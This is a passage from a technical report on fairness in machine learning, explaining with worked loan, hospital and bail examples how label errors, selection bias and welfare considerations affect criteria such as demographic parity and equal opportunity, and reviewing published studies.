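Suppose the bank accepts bands 3 and 4. It then accepts 70% of the repayers and 30% of the defaulters. For simplicity, let group a be identical, except that its records are correct.

If the errors are random, the records miss 20% of repayers in every band. The bank sees 400 repayers and accepts 280 of them, which is still 70%. In general, if the records include a share $\beta$ of the repayers at every score, the number of accepted repayers and the total number of repayers shrink by the same factor, so the measured true positive rate is correct. Any pair of thresholds that satisfies equal opportunity on the records therefore also satisfies it on the true outcome. Demographic parity also still holds, because it depends only on the share of applicants accepted.

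False positive rate parity fails. The 100 missed repayers now count as defaulters, and they have higher scores than most real defaulters. If $p$ is the true base rate in group b, the measured false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}^* + (1-\beta)\,p\,\text{TPR}^*}{1-\beta p}$$

which mixes the true false positive rate with the true positive rate. In the example it is 37%. To bring it down to group a's 30%, the bank has to raise group b's threshold to partway through band 3. It then accepts only about 24% of group b's defaulters and 61% of its repayers, compared with 30% and 70% in group a.

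The second kind of error favours the advantaged group. Suppose the records for group b are correct, but those for group a list 20% of its defaulters as repayers, regardless of score. The remaining recorded defaulters have the same spread of scores as before, so false positive rate parity still holds. Demographic parity holds too. But the misrecorded defaulters mostly have low scores, which lowers the measured true positive rate. In group a, the bank accepts 380 of 600 recorded repayers, or 63%. It can therefore satisfy equal opportunity on the records by accepting 63% of the repayers in group b, even though it accepts 70% of the true repayers in group a.

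The third kind of error affects the features instead of the labels. Suppose group b's past scores were all 20 points too low, and the bank corrects them after setting its thresholds. If half of group b passed the threshold on the old scores, more than half will pass on the corrected ones, so demographic parity fails. The shares of repayers and defaulters who pass change too. A criterion can still hold if the error doesn't affect the people it depends on. For example, if only the repayers' scores were wrong, false positive rate parity would still hold, because that criterion depends only on defaulters.

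| Error in the training data | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | False positive rate parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in group b recorded as unqualified, at a constant rate | Holds | Holds | Fails | Generally fails |
| Unqualified people in group a recorded as qualified, at a constant rate | Holds | Generally fails | Holds | Generally fails |
| Features of group b mismeasured | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

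Liao and Naghizadeh do not cover predictive parity. It would generally fail under both label errors, because each error affects only one group, changing how many of that group's accepted people count as qualified.

### A criterion can hold while both groups lose

Even when a criterion holds, the errors can still move the thresholds. Let $n_a$ and $n_b$ be the two groups' shares of all applicants. Under demographic parity, lowering the thresholds admits an equal fraction of each group, so the bank stops where the last applicants it admits break even on average:

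$$n_a\gamma_a(\theta_a) + n_b\gamma_b(\theta_b) = c$$

Suppose group a makes up 88% of applicants, and the last people approved have a 95% chance of repaying in group a and a 61% chance in group b. The average is 91%, the break-even rate. If the records miss 20% of group b's repayers, the 61% looks like 49% and the average falls to 89%. The bank thinks it is losing money on these applicants, so it raises both thresholds. Selection rates stay equal, but some people in both groups who would have repaid no longer get loans. The bank also earns less, because the original thresholds were the most profitable ones that kept selection rates equal.

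Without a constraint, the errors would affect only group b, but the effect could be much worse. The highest chance of repayment the bank can see in group b is $\beta$. If $\beta$ is below 10/11, meaning the records miss more than about 9% of repayers, nobody in group b appears worth the risk, so the bank rejects them all.

Equal opportunity also raises both thresholds, but it weights each group by how many of its members would repay instead of by its size. If few people in group b would repay, errors in their labels have less influence on the thresholds. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that when group b's base rate is low enough, a small amount of label error moves its threshold further under demographic parity than under equal opportunity. Demographic parity can therefore cost the bank more, although both criteria hold.

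Errors in favour of group a should have the opposite effect under demographic parity. Group a's applicants look safer than they are, so the bank lowers both thresholds and makes more loans that end in default. Liao and Naghizadeh state in their proposition that the thresholds rise in this case too, but their break-even condition implies that they fall.

### Tests on three datasets

Liao and Naghizadeh tested these results on real data to which they added errors. The first dataset gives repayment rates for white and Black people at each FICO score, a US credit score that runs from 300 to 850. White people make up 88% of the two groups and have a repayment rate of 76%, while Black people make up 12% and have a rate of 34%. The researchers treated these figures as true, then lowered the Black group's repayment rates to imitate repayments missing from the records. They simulated a bank that lost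 ten times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, and that chose its thresholds from the altered data.

Demographic parity and equal opportunity still held on the original data. When the bank enforced false positive rate parity, the gap in false positive rates on the original data grew from less than 1 percentage point to about 4. Equalized odds still nearly held, even though it includes false positive rate parity. Liao and Naghizadeh explain that in this dataset the true positive rates largely determined which pairs of thresholds could satisfy equalized odds, so the result doesn't apply generally.

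Both groups' thresholds rose as the errors increased, but less under equal opportunity than under demographic parity or equalized odds. The bank's profit fell under these three criteria but rose under false positive rate parity, because the bank gained more from Black borrowers than it lost on white ones. Without any constraint, even fairly low error rates led the bank to stop all lending to Black applicants.

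The other two datasets were Adult, used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and German credit, used to predict whether a loan applicant is a good risk. The disadvantaged groups were women in Adult and people under 30 in German credit. In both, the researchers flipped individual labels, trained models under each criterion, and fitted a straight line relating the true gap to the share of labels flipped. A slope of 0.5 means flipping another 10% of the labels widens the gap by about 5 percentage points.

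| Criterion enforced | Adult: women's high incomes marked low | Adult: men's low incomes marked high | German: good risks under 30 marked bad | German: bad risks over 30 marked good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.007 | 0.001 | −0.015 | −0.005 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.019 | 0.544 | 0.068 | 0.007 |
| False positive rate parity | 0.059 | 0.028 | 0.187 | 0.003 |
| Equalized odds | 0.056 | 0.575 | 0.131 | 0.166 |

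Demographic parity was stable throughout. In Adult, equal opportunity was almost unaffected by errors in women's labels but failed badly when low-earning men were labeled as high earners. False positive rate parity did worse when the errors were in women's labels, as the theory predicts, but the slope was only 0.059. A failure that the theory predicts may be small if the errors affect few people. Only about 11% of the women in Adult earn more than $50,000, so even if half of them were mislabeled, they would make up 6% of the women recorded as low earners.

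The German data contain one exception to the theory. Equal opportunity should have failed when bad risks over 30 were marked good, but its slope was only 0.007. Liao and Naghizadeh give two reasons. First, bad risks over 30 make up only 15.2% of the dataset, compared with 43.7% for good risks over 30, so if half of the bad risks were mislabeled, they would be only about 15% of the older people recorded as good risks. Second, the true positive rates started at 92% and 85%, which left little room to rise.

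### Errors that depend on the score

These experiments changed labels without regard to people's scores, so they can't show whether real errors are also unrelated to scores. *Fair-OBNC* (2024), a paper on correcting labels, distinguishes errors that depend only on the true outcome from errors that also depend on a person's features. The equal opportunity result requires errors within group b to depend only on the true outcome.

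That is often doubtful, because patients with poor access to care tend to have both missing diagnoses and low scores. The occasional offenders whom arrest records tend to miss probably have low risk scores too.

In the last column of the loan table, the records again miss 100 repayers in group b, but all of them are in bands 1 and 2. At the original threshold, the bank accepts 350 of the group's 400 recorded repayers, or 88%, although the share of true repayers it accepts is still 70%. To match group a's 70%, the bank raises group b's threshold until it accepts only 280 recorded repayers, who are 56% of the people in group b who would really repay. Equal opportunity then holds on the records, but a true repayer has a 70% chance of getting a loan in group a and a 56% chance in group b.

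More generally, let $\bar\beta$ be the share of all group b's repayers whom the records identify, and $\bar\beta_{acc}$ the share among those the bank accepts. Then

$$\text{TPR} = \text{TPR}^* \times \frac{\bar\beta_{acc}}{\bar\beta}$$

and equal opportunity survives only if the two shares are equal. If the errors fall mostly on high scorers, the ratio is below 1 and the bank lowers group b's threshold too far. Knowing how many repayers are missing overall is therefore not enough to tell whether the criterion holds, or even which group it favours. Demographic parity doesn't have this problem.

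Labels for one group can also be wrong in both directions. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) flipped 30% of women's labels in the Adult dataset at random and left men's labels correct. They trained one model without a constraint and another constrained to have equal true positive rates for women and men.

| | No constraint | Equal true positive rates |
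|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, women | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| True positive rate, men | 92.4% | 98.3% |
| False positive rate, women | 53.4% | 78.1% |
| False positive rate, men | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy, women | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| Accuracy, men | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The constraint narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 4.7 points to 1.8, but it made the model much less useful. About 69% of the men in the Adult dataset earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for every man would be nearly as accurate as the constrained model.

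Suppose women and men are alike and the model treats them the same way. Some women recorded as positive are actually negative, and a useful model selects them less often than women who are actually positive. The measured true positive rate will therefore be lower for women than for men, even though the actual rates are equal. The model can close this false gap by selecting actual positives and actual negatives at the same rate, but then its predictions carry no information about the true outcome.

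### Label errors do most damage when the model can identify the group

In the bank example, the score exists before the labels, so label errors can change only the thresholds. But developers usually train the score on the labels too. The effect on each group then depends on how easily the model can tell the groups apart, whether or not group membership is an input.

Suppose a hospital's records miss 25% of the ill patients in one group, which makes up half of all patients. A model trained on these records marks patients as ill if their predicted chance of illness is above 50%. Consider patients whose true chance is 60%. If the model can distinguish the groups, it predicts 45% for those in the first group and does not mark them as ill, but it predicts 60% for those in the other group and marks them as ill. If it can't distinguish the groups, it predicts the average, 52.5%, for all of these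 patients and marks them all as ill.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, report an experiment with medical images. In 11 combinations of dataset and group, they changed 25% of the group's positive labels to negative, trained models on the altered labels, and tested them on the original ones. Accuracy fell significantly only in combinations where another model could identify the group from the image with an AUC above 0.9, and most of the drop was in the group with the altered labels.

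Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found a similar pattern in a wider range of data. They relabeled some of the disadvantaged group's positives as negative, trained models without a fairness constraint, and tested them on the original labels. For comparison, they also trained models on correct labels after removing the disadvantaged group from the training data. The last four columns show the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points.

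| Data and group | AUC for identifying the group | Original labels | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Group removed from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 | 21 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 | 29 |
| Crime in US communities, race | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 | 28 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 | 6 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 | 11 |
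| German credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 | 6 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 | 16 |
| US employment, race | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

When all the positives were flipped, the four datasets where the group was easiest to identify had the largest gaps. Removing the group from the training data usually had a much smaller effect, which contradicts the common view that underrepresentation is a main cause of unfair models. With 20% of the positives flipped, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it in six of the eight cases, but in most of these the difference was no larger than the variation between runs. Ceccon and colleagues warn against treating the results as a reason to neglect inclusion, and suggest using scarce, high-quality data from disadvantaged groups to test models.

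In the COMPAS row, the gap doesn't show that the model became much worse at recognising positives in both groups. "Positive" here means a defendant who did not reoffend. With the original labels, the model recognised 85% of positives among white defendants and 68% among Black defendants. Flipping all the positive labels among Black defendants lowered these rates to 22% and 7%. The model could not easily tell the groups apart, so it applied much of the error to white defendants too, and the gap hardly changed. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) predicts that group fairness metrics will miss a uniform drop in performance like this.

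One possible remedy is to remove the features most closely related to the group. Ceccon and colleagues found that label errors widened the gap less when they did this. But a model that can't identify the affected group may spread the error across everyone, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that the affected group is better off.

Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers publish a *Data Bias Profile* with each dataset. It would report how well represented the disadvantaged group is, how easily a model can identify it, and how much better a model separates positives from negatives in the advantaged group. The last measure is meant to reveal label bias without access to correct labels. In nearly every dataset, it rose as the researchers flipped more labels, but it barely changed in COMPAS. The profile has no cut-off for how much bias is too much, and they acknowledge that biased data may be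 impossible to distinguish from accurate data in which the groups really differ.

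## Does distrust of the label justify imposing a fairness constraint?

Some fairness criteria survive some kinds of label error, so a developer who distrusts a label might impose a criterion deliberately, hoping that it will cancel out the error. A common argument for doing this has three steps:

1. The records show a difference between groups because the measurement is faulty.
2. The groups therefore have the same true base rate.
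3. A fair rule should therefore select the same share of each group.

Distrust of the label doesn't by itself justify a fairness constraint, because faulty measurement may explain only part of a recorded difference, or may hide a larger one. In the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients were sicker on average, and the cost label was biased against them. But they made up about 12% of the sample, so demographic parity would have cut their share of the automatic places from 17.7% to about 12%.

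The third step, from equal base rates to equal selection rates, also requires that the bank can predict repayment equally well in both groups. Suppose half of the applicants in each of two groups would repay a loan, but the bank has detailed histories only for the first group. It estimates a 90% chance of repayment for half of that group and a 10% chance for the other half, but a 50% chance for everyone in the second group. If the bank needs an 80% chance to break even, it will lend to half of the first group and nobody in the second, even though all its estimates are correct.

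### What you see, or equality underneath

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, separate the characteristics that a decision should depend on from the features that an organisation observes. For example, a college might want to admit students with grit, but it sees only applicants' answers to a survey about grit. Any claim that its decisions are fair depends on an assumption about how those answers relate to grit.

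Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. *What you see is what you get* means that the observed features reproduce the true similarities and differences between people almost exactly. *We're all equal* means that the true characteristics have almost the same distribution in every group, even if the observed features differ between groups. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) restates both in terms of outcomes. In this report's notation, the first is $Y^* = Y$, and the second is that $Y^*$ is independent of the group $A$. If the recorded base rates differ between groups, at least one of the assumptions must be false.

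Each assumption supports a different rule. If what you see is what you get, people with similar records are similar, so the college should treat them similarly whatever their group. If the groups are equal in the qualities that the records are meant to measure, the college should admit the same share of each group. Friedler and colleagues prove that, under that assumption, admitting equal shares avoids discrimination between groups, however inaccurate the records are. But their definition of discrimination compares whole groups, so the college may still admit the wrong people within each group.

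They also allow a second reading of "we're all equal". A college might accept that its tests measure current ability correctly, but decide to treat groups as equal because the differences between them come from things outside applicants' control, such as the quality of their schools. This reason for demographic parity doesn't depend on distrusting the label, so better measurement couldn't refute it, though it could refute the factual reading.

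Both assumptions can be false at once, for example when groups differ and biased measurement makes the difference look larger. Suppose a care programme has 800 places for two groups of 1,000 patients each. The records identify every ill patient in group a but only three quarters of those in group b. Suppose also that the programme can rank patients correctly within each group, so only the division of places between the groups is in doubt.

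| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 500 | 400 |
| Recorded as ill | 500 | 300 |
| Places if the programme follows the records | 500 | 300 |
| Places under demographic parity | 400 | 400 |
| Places if every ill patient has the same chance | 444 | 356 |

If the programme follows the records, it finds all the ill patients in group a and 75% of those in group b. Under demographic parity, it finds 80% of those in group a and all of those in group b. Friedler and colleagues also conclude that in such cases each approach discriminates, but against a different group. The fair division lies in between, and the programme can't calculate it without estimating the real difference between the groups.

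### When equal opportunity corrects the label

A developer who cares only about accuracy may also have a reason to impose a fairness constraint. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, the most accurate rule that satisfies equal opportunity on biased data is also the most accurate on the true data.

The following example meets their conditions. A bank can sort applicants into promising and unpromising. In both groups, 80% of promising applicants and 20% of unpromising ones would repay, but the records list half of group b's repayers as defaulters.

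| | Applicants | Would repay | Recorded as repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a, promising | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| Group a, unpromising | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Group b, promising | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Group b, unpromising | 100 | 20 | 10 |

If every mistake counts the same, the best rule accepts all promising applicants. But only 40% of group b's promising applicants have a record of repaying, so a developer who minimises errors on the records will reject the whole group.

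Equal opportunity rules this out, because if the bank accepts nobody in group b, its true positive rate there is zero, so it must also accept nobody in group a. Rejecting the promising applicants in group b would remove 20 recorded errors, but rejecting those in group a would add 240. The developer therefore accepts promising applicants in both groups. This satisfies the constraint as measured on the records, because promising applicants are 80% of the recorded repayers in each group.

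| Rule | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint: accept promising applicants in group a only | 79% | 74% |
| Equal opportunity: accept promising applicants in both groups | 77% | 80% |

A developer who tested both rules on the records would conclude that fairness lowers accuracy by two points, when it actually raises it by six. *How to be fair?* (2024) describes an experiment in which Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) made this comparison. They added increasing amounts of label bias and selection bias to a dataset, and scored models on both fair data and biased data. They argue that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and fairness is a false notion, but acknowledge that all their fairness-aware models failed under selection bias except a semi-supervised one, which also learned from unlabelled cases.

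### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on several assumptions about the true data and the errors:

- The best rule selects the same share of each group.
- The best rule is wrong equally often in each group, and its errors are spread evenly over the people it selects and the people it rejects.
- Only group b's data are biased, and the chance that a positive gets a negative label is the same for everyone in the group.
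- The developer has unlimited data and can use a different rule for each group.

The first two assumptions imply that the true base rates are equal, so the theorem relies on the second step of the original argument. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings, but suggest the assumption is reasonable for some crimes, where groups offend at similar rates but police arrest them at very different rates.

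There is also a limit on the amount of bias. Let $r$ be group b's share of the population, $\nu$ the share of its positives with a negative label, and $\eta$ the error rate of the best rule. If label errors are the only problem, Blum and Stangl's condition simplifies to

$$1-2\eta > 2r\nu(1-\eta)$$

The left side measures how clearly correct labels support the best rule, and the right side measures how much the errors in group b weaken that support. In the example, $\eta$ is 0.2 and $\nu$ is 0.5, so the condition holds if group b makes up less than 75% of applicants.

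Above that limit, the constraint does harm. Suppose the group sizes are reversed, with 200 applicants in group a and 800 in group b. Rejecting the promising applicants now adds 60 recorded errors in group a and removes 80 in group b, so the developer rejects everyone. The promising applicants in group a would have got loans without the constraint, so it makes them worse off, and it doesn't help anyone in group b.

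The method can fail when base rates are unequal, even if every label is correct. Suppose half of group a is promising but only a fifth of group b, with the same repayment rates as before. The best rule then accepts 80% of the repayers in group a and 50% of those in group b, because a larger share of group b's repayers look unpromising. Equal opportunity would force the bank to abandon this rule. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to any distribution of data, but still requires the most accurate rule to be fair to begin with. The constraint can help a developer recover the best rule despite a flawed label if that rule is fair, but it can't show that the rule is fair.

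Blum and Stangl find that equalized odds does not recover the best rule from data with label errors, because repayers mislabeled as non-repayers distort the measured false positive rate. They say that demographic parity fails too, which is true if some of group b's positives are missing from the data, since their absence changes the share of the group that looks promising. But changing labels alone does not affect how promising anyone looks, so under their assumptions the best rule still selects equal shares of both groups. Demographic parity then works under the same condition as equal opportunity.

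### Reweighting the data

A developer can give some training examples more weight than others instead of constraining the rule. In the bank example, half of group a has a record of repaying, compared with 50 of the 200 people in group b. Counting each of those 50 three times raises group b's share to half as well. Group b's promising applicants then count as 120 repayers and 60 defaulters, and its unpromising applicants as 30 repayers and 90 defaulters, so a model trained on the weighted data selects the right people.

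Blum and Stangl prove that reweighting works for label errors alone but can fail if people are also missing from the data. Suppose 100 of 400 people in group b would repay, and the bank can identify them perfectly. The records omit 200 of the 300 defaulters and list half of the repayers as defaulters. This leaves 50 recorded repayers among 200 people, or 25%, which is the true rate. If group a's rate is also 25%, reweighting changes nothing, even though half of group b's repayers are still recorded as defaulters. An equal opportunity constraint would recover the right rule in this case.

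In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum (2019) developed a more general method. They assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion. They also assume that whoever assigned the recorded labels was trying to be accurate, in the sense that the recorded labels are the closest to the true ones among all labels with the same amount of bias. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions.

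For demographic parity, this implies that bias multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. To find weights that undo this bias, the algorithm trains a model, measures the gap in selection rates, gives more weight to positive examples from the group the model selects too rarely, and repeats. Jiang and Nachum prove that with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones, except that some kinds of people count for more than before.

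The assumption about odds is a strong one. This table compares it with records that miss a constant share of positives, as in Blum and Stangl's model:

| True chance of being positive | Recorded chance if bias divides the odds by 3 | Recorded chance if records miss a third of positives |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 25% | 10% | 17% |

Weights that correct the middle column would not exactly correct the last column, and a developer who sees only the records can't tell which pattern produced them.

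Jiang and Nachum tested the method on images of handwritten digits after changing 20% of the training labels to "2". Measured against the correct labels, a model trained without any adjustment was 88.2% accurate, compared with 96.2% for their method and 97.9% for a model trained on the true labels. However, they gave the algorithm the true rate of 2s, which was 10%. In a real dispute about label bias, people usually disagree about the true rate.

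*How to be fair?* includes experiments on five standard fairness datasets, but their results could be scored only against the recorded labels. Enforcing demographic parity on a dataset about crime in US communities reduced the gap in selection rates from 0.42 to 0.01 but raised the error rate from 12% to 30%. Some of the new errors might be corrections of biased labels, but we can't tell how many from the dataset. The paper also reports a test in which a technique called reweighing corrected selection bias but not label bias, so a developer needs to know which problem the data have before choosing weights.

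### Fair on the sample, unfair to the public

Even if every label is correct, a fairness constraint can fail because of who is missing from the data. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups would repay a loan. A bank approved all 100 in group a. In group b, it approved all 40 with high scores but only 10 of the 60 with low scores. It then chooses new thresholds that accept 80% of each group's known repayers, who are the people it approved before. In group b, it can do this by accepting only people with high scores, since they are 40 of the 50 known repayers. This accepts only 40% of everyone in group b who would repay, compared with 80% in group a.

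In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) call the remaining gap *residual unfairness* and prove that it disadvantages the same group as before if past decision makers gave that group less benefit of the doubt. The bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe arises differently, because officers act on information missing from the data, which distorts the predicted risks. In Kallus and Zhou's main case, past decisions depended only on recorded features, so the predictions are correct, but the people in the data are a poor basis for setting the thresholds.

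They illustrated this with New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict whether a person suspected of carrying a weapon was innocent, then adjusted it so that it would target innocent people at the same rate in every racial group. They used the city's population to estimate what would happen if police applied the adjusted model to everyone.

| Group | Innocent people targeted under equal opportunity | Innocent people targeted under equalized odds |
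|---|---|---|
| Every group, in the stop records | 11% | 14% |
| White, in the city | 11% | 15% |
| Black, in the city | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic, in the city | 15% | 19% |
| White Hispanic, in the city | 20% | 22% |
| Other, in the city | 16% | 17% |

The city figures come from giving more weight to people whose race and police precinct were underrepresented in the stops. This assumes that stopped people otherwise resemble residents of the same race and precinct, which is doubtful because the model's inputs include officers' reasons for suspicion. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the loan example shows that the problem does not depend on this assumption.

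### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel object to error-rate constraints even when the data are sound. They would have decision makers estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, then apply the same threshold to everyone. For pretrial detention, let $r(x)$ be the chance that a defendant with features $x$ will commit a violent crime if released. If detention costs $c_{\text{det}}$ and preventing a crime is worth $b_{\text{crime}}$, a judge should detain the defendant when

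$$r(x) \ge \frac{c_{\text{det}}}{b_{\text{crime}}}$$

This rule produces unequal error rates whenever groups have sufficiently different *risk distributions*, or proportions of people at each level of risk. Suppose every defendant has either a 10% or a 50% risk, and the threshold is 25%. In a group of 1,000 with 200 high-risk members, the rule detains 100 of the 820 people who would not offend, or 12%. In a group of 1,000 with 500 high-risk members, it detains 250 of the 700 who would not offend, or 36%. The false positive rates differ about threefold, even though the rule treats people with the same risk identically. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*, because error rates average over everyone above or below the threshold, while discrimination concerns the treatment of people close to it.

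Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated the harm from equalizing error rates with data from Broward County, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. They suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which makes a 25% risk the best threshold for detention. The best way to equalize false positive rates would be thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Their text assigns these figures the other way round, but the harms they describe fit only this order.) Courts would then jail white defendants whose risk is too low to justify it and release Black defendants with a higher risk. Since most victims of violence know the offender, Black communities would suffer much of the harm from those releases.

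A developer can also equalize false positive rates by making predictions worse. When Corbett-Davies and Goel gave low-risk and high-risk Black defendants the same average scores, fewer Black defendants crossed the threshold. By the time the false positive rates were equal, the AUC for Black defendants had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. This rule would choose which Black defendants to jail largely by chance rather than by risk.

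The 2023 journal version of the paper, which Corbett-Davies and Goel wrote with three co-authors, extends the argument to decisions with competing aims, such as a college's wish to admit students who are both well prepared and diverse. The five authors prove that common fairness criteria almost always lead to a policy with an alternative that everyone who values both aims would prefer, however they weigh them. In their admissions example, a class chosen to satisfy several of these criteria was both less diverse and less prepared than it could have been. They recommend that the college decide openly how much it values each aim and choose its policy accordingly.

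### A threshold also needs a sound label

The argument for a single threshold assumes that the risk estimates are right. In the bank example, the developer who rejects all of group b is following a threshold rule that accepts anyone with at least a 50% recorded chance of repaying. The records are faulty, so this rule is less accurate than equal opportunity and much harsher on group b.

Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that their analysis requires accurate labels, and call label bias perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. They don't think parity constraints generally solve it, and advise developers to look for outcomes that are easier to measure without bias. In Black and colleagues' simulated tax audits, for example, changing the label increased the underpaid tax found, while imposing equal true positive rates reduced it.

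They also recommend including race or sex in a model when this improves its predictions, because the model can then learn, for example, that a past drug arrest is less predictive for a Black defendant. However, they specify that this works only without label bias. Otherwise, the model can learn the bias, as happened when Mhasawade and colleagues added race to a model of patients' costs.

A constraint is most useful when no better label exists and outside evidence suggests that the groups have similar base rates. Equal opportunity is then practical because the developer doesn't need to know how many labels are wrong. If outside evidence shows how many, the developer can correct the risk estimates directly and keep a single threshold. In the bank example, if the bank knew that the records miss half of group b's repayers, it could double the estimated chance of repayment for that group's promising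 applicants from 40% to 80%. Ceccon and colleagues intend their Data Bias Profile to help predict when fairness interventions will be useful, but it relies on the disputed records.

Arrest data overstate Black people's relative offending for some crimes and understate it for others, so the case for constraining a criminal risk score depends on the offence. A constraint is easier to defend for a score that predicts drug arrests. A court that distrusted arrest data and therefore assumed equal rates of robbery and assault across racial groups might correct the label in the wrong direction.

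## What changes when fairness is measured in welfare instead of labels?

Measuring fairness in *welfare* means looking at how a decision affects the person it is about. A bank that applies a single risk threshold treats people with the same risk alike, but it will usually set the threshold where its own gains and losses balance, and its borrowers' gains and losses may balance at a different threshold. The bank can therefore predict repayment accurately, satisfy a fairness criterion on a correct label, and still make some of its customers worse off.

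### One loan, two break-even points

Suppose a loan is worth +1 to a borrower who repays it and −2 to a borrower who defaults, since a default ruins their credit. If the chance of repayment is $p$, the borrower's expected gain is

$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$$

which is positive when $p$ is above two thirds. The bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so its expected profit is $5p-4$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8.

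| Chance of repayment | Borrower's expected gain | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| 70% | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 90% | +0.7 | +0.5 |

The bank would reject the first two applicants. A decision based on the borrower's welfare would approve the applicant at 70% and reject the one at 60%. The bank and the borrowers can want different decisions even when they agree on every probability.

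The same gap can appear between groups. Suppose that in group a, 80% of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 15% chance. Group b has five equal-sized bands of applicants, with repayment chances of 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. The bank approves the top 80% of each group.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 80% | 80% |
| Repayers approved | 96% | 96% |
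| Borrowers who repay | 90% | 60% |
| Average gain per borrower | +0.7 | −0.2 |

The rule satisfies demographic parity and equal opportunity, and the label is correct, yet the average borrower in group b would have been better off without a loan. Predictive parity fails, which might alert an auditor. But if only 60% of borrowers in each group repaid, predictive parity would hold and both groups would be worse off on average.

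### Criteria written in terms of welfare

Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, trace such problems to four assumptions behind the usual criteria:

- A positive prediction is good for everyone who receives it. Loans to people who will default violate this.
- The decision does not affect the label. This fails if, for example, prison makes some people more likely to reoffend.
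- The aim is to predict a hidden fact about each person. This does not fit a lender that makes a series of decisions about the same customer.
- A decision about one person does not affect anyone else. This fails when a state draws electoral districts, because how well a district represents a voter depends on who else lives there.

Their version of demographic parity replaces the decision with its effect. Let $W$ be a person's welfare under the decision rule, and let $t$ be the lowest level that counts as a good outcome. *Welfare demographic parity* requires

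$$\Pr(W \ge t \mid A)$$

to be the same in every group. If a good outcome means getting a loan and repaying it, 72% of applicants in group a have one, compared with 48% in group b, so the bank's rule fails.

The welfare-based version of equal opportunity also changes who counts as qualified. A person is qualified, written $\Gamma=1$, if some available decision would be good for both the person and the decision maker. The criterion requires $\Pr(W \ge t \mid \Gamma=1, A)$ to be equal across groups. The bank's rule meets this requirement, because a loan is good for both sides when the borrower repays, and the bank approves 96% of repayers in each group. But group b's losses fall on people who default. The criterion doesn't count these losses, even though it is based on welfare, because it compares only the welfare of qualified people.

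Blandin and Kash tested their version of demographic parity on the German credit data, with women and men as the groups. They compared two decision trees with two support vector machines. The support vector machines were more accurate and had more equal approval rates and true positive rates across the groups. But the decision trees led to fewer defaults and spread them more evenly between women and men, so they did better on both cost and welfare.

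The result depends on a generous definition of a good outcome. Blandin and Kash assumed that applicants and the lender have the same utilities, and they counted any outcome except default as good. A lender that rejected every applicant would therefore satisfy their measure perfectly.

### How a prediction can make itself look fair

When a decision affects the label, a rule can satisfy equal opportunity by changing who counts as qualified. Blandin and Kash adapt an example from Imai and Jiang, in which a judge decides whether to detain or release 1,000 people. The label is positive if a person does not reoffend. There are four types of people: *dangerous* people reoffend whatever the judge does, *safe* people never reoffend, *preventable* cases reoffend only if released, and *backlash* cases reoffend only if detained.

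| Type | Minority, detained | Minority, released | Majority, detained | Majority, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 120 | 30 | 80 | 20 |
| Backlash | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Preventable | 80 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Safe | 40 | 160 | 40 | 160 |

An auditor who uses the label counts 300 people in each group who did not reoffend: the safe people, the backlash cases the judge released, and the preventable cases the judge detained. The judge released 180 of these 300 in each group, or 60%, so equal opportunity holds.

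But the judge also detained 40 backlash cases in the minority and 20 in the majority. Detention caused these people to reoffend, which removed them from the group who seem to have deserved release. Under the label, the detained preventable cases count as mistakes, although they would have reoffended if released.

Under Blandin and Kash's definition, the qualified people are those who would not reoffend if released (the safe and backlash cases), because release is good for them and the absence of a crime is good for the judge. The judge released 180 of the 260 qualified people in the minority (69%) and 180 of the 240 in the majority (75%), so the rule fails. A real auditor would have to estimate these numbers, because nobody can see how a detained person would have behaved if released.

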